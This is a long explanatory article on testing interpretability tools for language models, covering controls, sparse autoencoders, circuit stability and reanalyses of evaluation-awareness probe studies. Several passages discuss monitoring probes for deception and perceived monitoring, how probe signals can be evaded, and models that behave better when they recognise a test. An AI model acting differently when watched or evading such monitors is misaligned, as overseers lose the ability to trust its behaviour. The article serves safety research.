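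Removing the shared features changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the features had provided evidence for "True". But they removed the features instead of setting them to their averages, so part of the effect may be a general bias towards "False". The study also covers only one model and one layer.

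### An audit of three probes

In 2026 one author published a forum post auditing three probes with a set of checks called SIEVE. The post is not peer-reviewed and its experiments are small, but it shows how several of these controls work together.

The author trained a probe to detect whether a model believes it is being monitored, and the probe had an AUROC of 1.00. The monitored and unmonitored prompts differed in a tag stating whether the user was on a free tier, from which the model could infer whether the conversation would be used for training. Deleting the tag lowered the AUROC to 0.50, while deleting a random span of the same length lowered it only to 0.88. The author concluded that the probe was reading the tag rather than the model's belief.

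That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The tag was also the model's only evidence that it was monitored. Without it, the model could not tell the two conditions apart, so even a perfect measure of its belief would fall to 0.50. A better test would be to state the same fact in different words and check whether the probe still works.

Steering along this probe's direction changed behaviour no more than steering along a random direction did. The author called the result inconclusive because the target behaviour was almost entirely absent.

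The audit used a refusal direction from earlier research as a positive control. Its AUROC was 0.97, against 0.59 for a text baseline. Ablating it cut the refusal rate from 0.79 to 0.47, while ablating a random direction changed the rate by 0.02. Adding the direction raised the rate to 0.98, a larger effect than any control had. Subtracting it changed the rate by 0.18, barely more than the 0.17 change from an orthogonal direction. The checks can therefore detect a direction that the model depends on, though even this one didn't pass every steering test.

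### Does a monitoring probe need causal evidence?

The third probe in the audit was a published deception detector by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It beat a text baseline on new data, but the audit's author found no published steering or ablation results for it and judged the evidence insufficient to certify it as a causal monitor.

A probe that only flags cases for review arguably doesn't have to read information that the model uses. A barometer helps to predict storms without causing them, and such a probe only needs to predict accurately under the conditions where people will use it. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026), for example, uses a probe to anticipate when an agent will need to store or recall information, compares the probe with baselines built from text and metadata, and describes its claims as predictive rather than causal.

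Requiring causal influence could exclude useful monitors. The probes for corrupted tool results are most useful when the model accepts a bad result, and in those cases it has failed to act on the information the probe reads. Causal evidence also does not show that a probe will have few false alarms in deployment.

According to the forum post, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes probes that trigger a further check, after which another system can block the output. The full system caught 94.8% of the relevant biology cases and 81.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Those figures are direct evidence of whether the safeguard works, regardless of whether the model uses the information that the probe reads, but they don't show how well the probe performs alone.

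The reply holds if researchers can test the probe on correctly labelled cases that resemble deployment, at the threshold they will use, and if they keep checking it as the model and its users change. The monitoring probe that depended on a tag would fail such a test on cases without the tag, so researchers could find the problem without steering the model.

The case for relying on a probe's accuracy alone is much weaker for strategic deception, because researchers lack cases they can label with confidence and so can't measure that accuracy directly in deployment. Evidence that the model uses the probe's direction when it deceives would give some reason to expect the signal to persist in new situations, but no guarantee, since the model might also deceive without using that direction. The same concern arises when developers train a model against a probe, or users search for inputs that evade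 it, because the signal can disappear while the behaviour remains.

The reply also fails when somebody uses a monitor's score to explain the model's behaviour. The researcher comparing formal and casual prompts wants to know whether the model treats formal requests as tests. A probe that predicts the labels under stable conditions could help her find relevant cases, but she would need interventions to show that the model uses the information that the probe reads.

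Developers may sometimes be able to get both detection and causal influence from the same probe. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later layers. This made them much better for steering and largely preserved their ability to detect concepts.

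## How does the tool behave where the right answer is known?

Another way to check a tool is to use it on a case where nobody disputes the answer. The best-known example is a brain scan of a dead fish.

In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They showed the salmon 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what each person was feeling.

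A typical scan consists of about 130,000 small cubes, or voxels. For each voxel, Bennett and colleagues compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if p was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. This produced one active cluster in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

If nothing affects any voxel, a threshold of 0.001 will still mark about 130 out of 130,000 as active. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the chosen error rate by the number of tests, which here lowers the threshold to 0.05/130,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Bennett and colleagues tried a less strict method that accounts for similar signals in neighbouring voxels, and another that limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels marked active. Neither method left any active voxels, even with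 the error rates relaxed from 5% to 25%.

The team first presented the salmon study as a poster in 2009, when many researchers skipped this correction. They found that 74% of the 260 fMRI studies they checked from 2008 in *NeuroImage* had used a correction, compared with only 9 of 42 (21%) at a conference poster session. The study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits the study with changing how researchers think about corrections in fMRI.

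The salmon is a negative control, a case that lacks the effect, so a sound tool should detect nothing. A positive control is a case that has the effect, which a sound tool should detect. Correcting for multiple comparisons removed the salmon's false positives because they came from random noise across many tests, but it would not have removed a systematic error.

The researcher who compares formal with casual prompts needs controls for both false positives and false negatives. To test her statistics, she can repeatedly split her casual prompts into random halves and check that about 5% of the comparisons give p < 0.05. To test her probe, she can pad casual prompts with neutral sentences, which should not make them seem more like tests. If the scores rise, the probe is responding to length. As a positive control, she can use prompts that plainly announce a test. If the probe misses those,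 failing to find a difference between formal and casual prompts would be little evidence that none exists.

### Randomising the network

A common negative control for interpretability methods is a network with random weights, because it has learned nothing. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) compared saliency maps before and after replacing a network's learned weights with random ones. A map that barely changes can't be showing what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) reports that the 2018 study found saliency maps can still look plausible after the weights are randomised. Much of a map's structure can come from the image itself.

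### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Researchers have since applied the same control to sparse autoencoders, which try to break activations into interpretable features. These rest on the hypothesis that a model can represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, by giving each concept a direction and using only a few at a time. The autoencoder is a small network with two parts. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers z, most of which are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by multiplying each number by a learned direction and adding up the results:

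x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping most of the z values at zero, for example by zeroing all but the k largest. Each position in z is a latent, and researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept.

An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model interpret them. The model reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation. It then uses the explanation to judge whether marked words in a set of passages activate the latent. The AUROC of these judgments is the latent's interpretability score.

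Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this score on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted autoencoders to the ordinary trained models and to three random versions of each:

- the model's original weights, before any training;
- new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones;
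- the same, but keeping the trained embeddings, which are the vectors that represent each token at the model's input.

A stricter control kept all the trained weights but replaced every input token's embedding with fresh random noise. The same word therefore had a different vector each time it appeared, so no explanation should have worked.

In the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones, while the noise control stayed near chance. For the largest model, a summary on the website Paper Notes lists AUROCs of 0.79 with trained weights, 0.87 to 0.88 for the random versions and 0.50 for the noise control. These figures are second-hand, and Heap and colleagues say only that the curves for trained and random models overlap.

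The high scores had some basis, because the latents in random networks were easy to explain. Most responded to a single word or a few words. One latent in an untrained network responded to "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, student essays or vehicle documents. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The activity became more spread out in later layers of the trained models but stayed concentrated in the random ones. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their explanations well, a difference that the average score did not show.

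The control sometimes does separate trained from random networks. Random versions of the smallest Pythia models had relatively low scores, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies of one-layer language models and chess-playing networks in which the trained versions did clearly better.

### Testing probes against random networks

Méloux and colleagues found a similar problem with probes. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through BERT with random weights and averaged each sentence's activations. Several of the main directions of variation in these averages correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

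They propose a test that replaces chance with a more demanding comparison:

1. Apply the method to the trained network and record its score, T.
2. Randomise the weights, repeat the whole method, including training a new probe, and record the new score.
3. Do this for B random networks and compute

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With B = 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. A researcher who tests all 12 layers of the standard version of BERT and applies Bonferroni's correction needs p ≤ 0.0042, which requires at least 239 random networks.

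Méloux and colleagues tried the test on three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. In the sentiment task, every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. In the part-of-speech task, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. In the third task, probes read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a small Pythia model, and the final layers did clearly better than random layers that received the same trained embeddings.

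A test with fully random weights limits how often dead-salmon artifacts occur, so the claim that none can remain is slightly too strong. At a threshold of 0.05, up to 5% of true null hypotheses will still give a significant result.

### What a random network preserves

A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still contain information about the text it receives. Suppose its input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

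Wx = (WD)z.

The features in z are unchanged except for their directions. An autoencoder that finds them has found real features, but they came from the text rather than from the network's training. Heap and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and their small simulations suggest that random networks may even make some inputs sparser.

If a tool also succeeds on a random network, that is strong evidence against the claim that training created the representation, but not against the claim that the activations contain the information. Méloux and colleagues apply this distinction to their own results, noting that the early and late layers of BERT may well encode parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. Used this way, a random network works much like a surface baseline.

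A random network can also be too weak a baseline. In the task with places, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates, and passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38%. A trained model that only copied its embeddings from layer to layer would beat the random network by about 7 percentage points without computing anything about geography. To show that the layers improve the model's representation of location, a researcher also has to compare them with the embeddings.

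Méloux and colleagues list several alternatives to randomising every weight. The right choice depends on the question:

| Control | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Random layers with trained embeddings | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| Random weights in one block of layers | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
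| Random rotation of the activations | Does the result depend on individual neurons, or only on the overall geometry? |
| Checkpoint from early in training | Did the result appear before or after that point? |
| Shuffled labels | Is there any link between the activations and the labels beyond chance? |

A rotation preserves every distance and angle between activations, so a linear probe retrained on the rotated activations should do about as well as before. This control therefore doesn't test a typical probing claim. It's more useful for testing a claim that a particular neuron represents a concept. An early checkpoint is a weak negative control, because the model may already have learned the concept by then.

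The way the random weights are drawn also affects the results. Heap and colleagues found that random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model's than the original untrained weights did. They suspect this is due to the size of the weights. A comparison between trained and untrained models may therefore partly reflect a difference in weight scale.

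### Randomising the tool

Researchers can also keep the trained model and randomise part of the tool. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built three restricted autoencoders. The first had random decoder directions that never changed during training. The second could adjust its decoder directions only if each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The third had a fixed random encoder, so it could learn little about when each latent should be active.

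They compared these with fully trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance in the activations explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

If these scores measured whether an autoencoder had found the model's own features, the fully trained ones should have won easily.

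However, the restricted autoencoders can learn more than the word "random" suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The adjustable autoencoder's directions could therefore move much closer to real features. Even when the decoder directions are fixed, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, which is what the interpretability score measures. The results are good evidence that the scores can't distinguish a full solution from a restricted one, but they don't show that the trained autoencoders learned nothing.

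### Several explanations can fit equally well

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Estimation error: the method had too little data to find the best explanation.
- Misspecification: none of the explanations the method considers is adequate, for example because it allows only linear features and the model uses others.
- Non-identifiability: several different explanations fit the evidence equally well, and the method reports one of them.
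- Mismatch between estimate and claim: the method measured one thing and the researcher claimed another.

They consider non-identifiability the root cause of most of the field's problems, and illustrate it with a network simple enough to understand completely. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher wants to find the circuit, the set of nodes that produces the behaviour. She tests each candidate set by setting the internal nodes outside it to 0 and checking whether the output stays the same.

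| | X = 1 | X = 0 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits are perfect on ordinary inputs (the first two columns). More data won't distinguish them, and neither will a preference for small circuits, because A alone and B alone are equally small. Forcing each node to 1 does distinguish them, because only the circuit with both nodes matches the whole network every time. Without those interventions, a researcher would reasonably conclude that either node is enough.

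The same redundancy can make ablation misleading, because removing A leaves the output unchanged even though A is connected to it. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2023 study of this "hydra effect" in language models, in which removing an apparently important component did not change behaviour because other pathways compensated. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal such pathways.

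Non-identifiability seems a less convincing explanation for the probe that read sentiment from a random BERT. The random network preserves information about which words a review contains, and the probe picks it up. Concluding that BERT had computed the sentiment would be the fourth failure on the list. A comparison with a random network or a surface baseline would correct that mistake, but better interventions would not.

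Méloux and colleagues also discuss a more practical objection, that explanations may only need to be useful, whether or not they are unique. They reply that an explanation can also pass a test of usefulness by accident if the test has no negative control and no estimate of uncertainty. They exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

### Positive controls

A tool that never detects anything would pass every negative control, so researchers also need cases where there is something to detect. The refusal direction in the earlier audit of three probes was one such case, but the evidence for that comes from previous experiments. Researchers can be more certain of the answer if they build the case themselves.

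Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. The researchers gave the autoencoders 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active features, then checked how closely each true feature matched its nearest learned direction.

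In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, which would usually be considered a reasonably good reconstruction, but they recovered almost none of the features. One of these recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which allows exactly k active latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features.

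In the more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Each of the four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. A researcher who looked only at the variance explained would have rated all four about equally.

Other positive controls are complete networks built around a known mechanism. Tracr is a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program's author knows where the network stores each intermediate result, and can check whether a probe finds it and whether an ablation has the expected effect. However, compiled networks are much tidier than ordinary ones. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers that are somewhat more realistic because they were trained, rather than compiled, to follow known circuits.

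For properties such as deception, researchers can train a model to pursue a hidden objective and ask auditors who don't know the objective to find it. Some of the models they audit should have no hidden objective, because otherwise a team that finds something suspicious in every model would appear successful. Researchers have already found weaknesses in Braun's contamination test and in most of Cooney's lie detectors by using specially trained models.

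### From planted mechanisms to natural ones

Failing a positive control is stronger evidence against a tool than passing is for it, particularly when the control favours the tool. Korznikov and colleagues tested four types of sparse autoencoder on artificial activations that exactly followed the assumption behind the method, that activations are sparse sums of directions. Three of the four types still missed most of the features.

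Even so, their control may be harder than a real model in one respect, because directions interfere with each other more when they share fewer dimensions. If the directions are random and equally strong, 20 active features in 100 dimensions create interference of about √(20/100) = 0.45 times the strength of a single feature. With 160 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a typical setting in their experiments, this falls to √(160/2,304) = 0.26. The low recovery rates may therefore not carry over to Gemma. But TopK's near-perfect result in the simpler version shows that this much interference didn't make the problem unsolvable.

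Success carries over even less reliably. In a simulation by Heap and colleagues, sparse autoencoders recovered artificial features almost perfectly when there were 512 features in 256 dimensions and the penalty for active latents was well chosen. Most of Korznikov and colleagues' autoencoders failed with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. The two experiments also differ in other ways, but if success on one artificial problem doesn't carry over to another, it is weak evidence about a language model.

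A detection rate measured on planted mechanisms may not hold for mechanisms that arise in ordinary training, and a larger sample doesn't solve this problem. If a tool finds 9 out of 10 planted mechanisms, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. Planting 1,000 more would narrow the interval, but it would still apply only to mechanisms planted in the same way.

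Natural mechanisms are probably harder to find than planted ones. A compiled program may keep each variable separate, while a trained network can spread a variable over many neurons and mix it with other variables. Training a model on a narrow set of examples may also leave an unusually strong trace. The planted property may not be the intended one, as with the model that gives wrong answers to users called Alice but isn't trying to deceive them.

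Researchers can make positive controls more informative by varying them. They can plant the same property in models using several training methods, then develop the tool on models from some methods and test it on models from the rest. They can also weaken the property in steps to find the faintest version the tool still detects. If a deception probe detects only the strongest planted cases, a negative result on an ordinary model is weak evidence that the model isn't deceptive.

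## Does the result survive a change of prompt, data or code?

Every study also depends on choices outside its research question, such as the exact wording of a prompt or how the code averages activations. The researcher comparing formal and casual prompts had to pick one set of known tests to train her probe. If another equally sensible set would have given a different answer, her result partly reflects that choice.

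### Incidental choices as sources of variance

Classical test theory puts all inconsistency into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues published in 1972, splits that error into parts, such as raters, test questions and occasions, and estimates how much each contributes (*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, 2025). These sources of error are called facets. The thing that the scores should describe, such as a student or a model, is called the object of measurement.

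To estimate the parts, a researcher can measure every model with every prompt on every set of questions. Suppose two models get these scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The models have the same average, and so do the prompts. All the variation comes from the interaction between model and prompt, with each prompt favouring a different model. A researcher who used only prompt 1 would conclude that A is ahead, and adding more test questions would make her more certain.

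In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described a statistical mistake he called the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Researchers would run an experiment on a sample of words, then use a test that treated those words as the only ones in the language. The test accounted for variation between participants but not between words, so a significant result might have been true only of the words they picked. A study that compares models using only one prompt makes the same mistake. Its confidence interval can show how much the result might change with new questions, but not with a new prompt.

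### Averaging over prompts and questions

When researchers measure several models with the same k prompts and the same n blocks of test questions, the reliability of the comparison is

Eρ² = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn)).

Here σ²_m is the variance of the models' true scores, meaning their averages over all the prompts and questions the researchers would accept. σ²_mp is the variance from the interaction between model and prompt, σ²_mi is the variance from the interaction between model and item block, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. Eρ² is roughly the expected correlation between the models' scores in this study and their scores in another study of the same size with new prompts and questions.

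With invented variances of 1 for the models, 4 for model-by-prompt, 0.3 for model-by-item and 1 for the residual, the formula gives:

| Prompts (k) | Item blocks (n) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/6.3 = 0.16 |
| 1 | 10 | 1/5.13 = 0.19 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/1.8 = 0.56 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1/1.3 = 0.77 |
| 25 | 4 | 1/1.245 = 0.80 |

Adding questions barely helps if there is only one prompt, no matter how many questions are added. Adding prompts helps a great deal, but not enough to reach the conventional standard of 0.80 with only one block of questions.

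The formula leaves out effects that are the same for every model, such as a prompt that raises all the scores equally, because they don't change the ranking. These effects do change each model's absolute score, so that score is usually less reliable than the ranking.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI judges. Different judges favour different systems, and adding test items cannot remove the variance this causes. The paper also repeats each measurement three times, because a single run per combination can't separate the highest-order interaction from random noise.

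Prompts don't always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treated three common prompting strategies as a sample from a larger set and reported that the variance from prompts, including their interaction with the models, was small compared with other sources of variance. Researchers therefore have to estimate the variance from prompts for their own measurement.

### Probes for evaluation awareness

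Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. In 2025, Nguyen and colleagues built a probe for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their workshop paper, *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, reports that the probe generalised to real test and deployment prompts. The usual probe is the direction from the average activation on deployment prompts to the average on evaluation prompts, similar to Li and Kim's grammaticality probe.

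Two later studies used this method to examine whether larger models are more aware of being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, measured 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters. They reported that the probe's score rises with model size as a power law, and that this could help forecast deceptive behaviour in future models.

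Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, measured 11 models and found no such law. In the Gemma 2 family, AUROC fell from 0.756 to 0.586 as size increased, while in Qwen 2.5 it rose, fell, then partly recovered. Manek also found that the layer where the probe works best moved from late in the smaller models to early in the larger ones.

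### The same method with different wording

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how changing only the wording affects this kind of score. Noël wrote six passages telling a model that it is being evaluated and six telling it that it is in ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. Each pair surrounded the same task text. For each model, Noël built a direction from every pair and tested it on the 400 items used in the two earlier studies. The score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5 at any layer.

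The main experiment used four Qwen2.5 models. The table shows three of the 36 pairs. All three use the same evaluation passage, which describes a trial that human supervisors are watching. The last column shows the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

| Deployment passage | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent midway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
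| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher could conclude that evaluation awareness rises with model size, falls with it or is unrelated to it, depending on which deployment passage they used. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and it was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15.

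A correlation across four models can easily be extreme by chance, so Noël split the test items in half 20 times and calculated each pair's trend separately on both halves. The trends in the two halves correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to about 0.874 for the full set of items. So the trend depends on the wording and is not just noise from the choice of test items. But the differences behind it can be small, as in the first row of the table, where AUROC rises only from 0.67 to 0.72.

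The directions also depended on the wording. Cosine similarity was 0.9995 between two directions built from the same passages but different tasks, and averaged 0.37 between directions built from different pairs of passages.

Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. The model-by-prompt interaction was 13.4 times as large as the model-by-item interaction. Current practice uses one pair of passages, which gave a reliability of 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise reliability to only 0.021, while unlimited pairs of passages with the study's own items would raise it to 0.541.

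The number of pairs a researcher would need is uncertain. Noël estimates that about nine would give a reliability of 0.80, but this assumes that models differ as much as the published scores suggest. With the smaller differences that Noël measured, adding pairs alone would never reach 0.80. Also, 36 pairs made from 12 passages are not 36 independent samples, and treating them as independent would have put the reliability of the full design at 0.629 instead of 0.257.

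### Choices that papers don't report

Two teams can follow the same published description and still write different code. Noël wrote 12 versions of the analysis, all consistent with the published method. They differed in which layers they included, whether they dropped certain tokens before averaging, whether they shortened long prompts, and which line-ending characters they used. When Noël added implementation as a facet, it accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. Requiring the result to hold across implementations as well as prompts and items reduced reliability from 0.526 to 0.041.

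During the project, saving the prompts to a spreadsheet file and reloading them changed their line endings. This changed how the models split the text into tokens and reversed the sign of a headline result.

Chaudhary and colleagues also ran one model with three chat templates and found that the developer's default gave a substantially higher peak score. They suggest that the alternatives lack adjustments made for the model. That may be true, but it means the score describes the combination of model and template.

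*Hidden Evaluation Awareness*, an unsigned blog post, ran Gemma 3 models with and without an instruction to guess whether a text came from testing or deployment. Including the instruction when building the probe lowered AUROC for the 1B model and substantially raised it for the 4B model. According to the post, Nguyen and colleagues used the instruction only when building the probe, while Chaudhary's team also used it when testing the probe.

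### How well a direction without content scores

The items labelled as tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions and those labelled as deployment are requests from real users, so the labels are confounded with format. Noël found that a bag-of-words baseline separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" for tests and "write" for real requests. Length alone gives only 0.595. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* tested probes on prompts that partly separate format from purpose, and found that the probes mostly responded to the structured format of benchmarks and failed to generalise across free-form prompts.

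Because the two groups of items differ in so many ways, even an arbitrary direction will separate them to some extent, and choosing the best layer raises its score further. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore too low a baseline for a probe. Noël instead adapted the control tasks described earlier. Manek's direction is an average of differences between paired activations. Noël randomly reversed the signs of these differences before averaging, which removes any consistent link with evaluation but leaves the rest of the method unchanged.

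These content-free control directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores for the four Qwen2.5 models. The percentage was lowest for the 0.5B model, where the controls averaged 0.148 and the published score was 0.211. For the 7B model, the controls scored higher than the published 0.190.

The comparison also depended on prompt format. Manek's released code contains two prompt formats and no record of which one produced the published results. Only one model beat the control by at least two standard deviations under the first format, and two other models did under the second.

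### What remains of the published results

Noël could reanalyse the two scaling studies only because both teams had released their files, which most teams doing this kind of study don't do. In Chaudhary and colleagues' study, the correlation with model size fell from 0.600 to 0.561 after Noël subtracted the score that choosing the best layer would produce by chance. The trend remained because this chance score, though typically about 30% of the reported value, hardly increased with model size.

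Noël could apply only this correction, because testing content-free directions would have required the study's contrast prompts and new runs of all 15 models. The trend also depends on leaving out the Qwen family, which didn't follow it. Chaudhary and colleagues, who show the Qwen results in an appendix, cited reports that these models had seen benchmark data in training. In Noël's experiment, the smaller Qwen2.5 models outscored the larger ones under 18 of the 36 pairs. Contamination should affect a model's scores whatever the wording, so an unusual pattern under one prompt is not enough to show that a model was contaminated.

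Noël judges that the data can't establish Manek's finding about the best layer. Several layers often have nearly the same AUROC, so a slightly different sample of test items can change which one scores highest. When Noël resampled the items, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's depth, and in one case across 83%. The shift Manek reported within Qwen 2.5 is larger than the typical figure, from 97% of the way through the 3B model to 2% of the way through the 14B one. It may be real, but showing that would require the full range of best layers for each model.

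Noël also attributes the disagreement between the two studies to the choice of prompt, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Both teams built their directions from the same 203 contrasting prompts, which Nguyen and colleagues had released. They tested different models, and they may have handled the extra instruction differently. Noël's experiment shows that wording could produce such a disagreement, but not that it produced this one. Both published correlations lie within Noël's range, but this is weak support because a range from −0.99 to +0.94 includes almost any correlation.

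Two of the released score files also have their rows and columns swapped relative to the others, and the sign of a published trend depends on which arrangement the authors intended. Noël takes no position on which one they intended and has contacted both teams.

### Limits of Noël's study

Noël's preprint has a single author, and its main estimates come from four models in one family. Noël later repeated the experiment on two other families:

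| Family | Models | Correlations with size | Share of pairs with a positive correlation | Variance from the model | Reliability with one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% | 0.012 |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% | 0.067 |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% | 0.263 |

The 0.012 differs from the earlier 0.018 because this comparison uses a slightly different convention. In all three families, changing the wording could reverse the trend, and the model-by-prompt interaction accounted for more variance than the model did. But the 0.8% clearly does not generalize. In OLMo-2, five out of six pairs gave higher scores to larger models, so there may be a real trend that a single unrepresentative prompt would hide.

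Also, Noël wrote the passages to differ from each other, and passages closer to what researchers normally write might produce less variance. The same is true of the 12 versions of the code.

The preprint dates from August 2026, and nobody seems to have published a direct reply or an independent replication. The closest thing to a counterargument is *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, by Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), from the same month. Their probes distinguished benchmark questions from real user conversations in all six models they tested, with AUROCs above 0.7 at the best layer, and outperformed a random direction. In the four models they steered, moving activations along the probe's direction could also make the models more likely to write that they were being tested.

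This doesn't contradict Noël, who makes no claim about whether models represent being tested. The steering results are useful evidence that these directions affect what models write. But Heidari and colleagues used the same 16 contrasting pairs throughout, so their study can't show whether a comparison between models would hold with new wording. The probe's performance also depended on which tokens they used. In one model, it was near chance beyond the earliest layers when they used only the last token, but it worked in the middle layers when they averaged over all tokens.

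### Circuits found from different data and settings

The same problem affects the search for circuits, the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) examined methods that score every connection in a model by how much replacing its signal changes the output. The methods average these scores over a dataset and keep the most important connections as the circuit.

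They tested three small language models on three standard tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits share by the number that appear in either. This overlap is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections.

| What changed | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Examples resampled at random from the same dataset | 0.56 |
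| A new dataset of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Changing the method's settings had larger effects. In one Llama model, on a task about completing a range of years, two combinations of settings produced circuits with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only 3 connections, an overlap of 0.086. Each circuit gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of inputs, so neither is clearly better by this measure.

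The lowest overlap in the comparison, 0.071, is less informative. It comes from circuits of 9 and 6 connections that gave a different answer from the full model on about 69% of inputs, so neither was a good explanation of the model.

Some of the instability comes from the method and some from the model. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of connections in GPT-2 small exactly, the importance of a typical connection varied between inputs by about half its average. With a fast approximation, the variation often exceeded the average.

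In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a more principled way to score connections. Its circuits were at least as stable under resampling as those from the previous best method, and often more stable. The method did not stop circuits from depending on the prompt's wording. When they looked for a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small, the templates for subject-verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits from different groups shared almost no connections.

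The high overlap under paraphrasing in the table doesn't necessarily contradict this, because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the agreement task, and they averaged over many prompts before choosing a circuit, which can hide differences between templates. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in countless ways. They showed the pattern only in small models on a few narrow tasks, so it's too early to generalize to language models as a whole.

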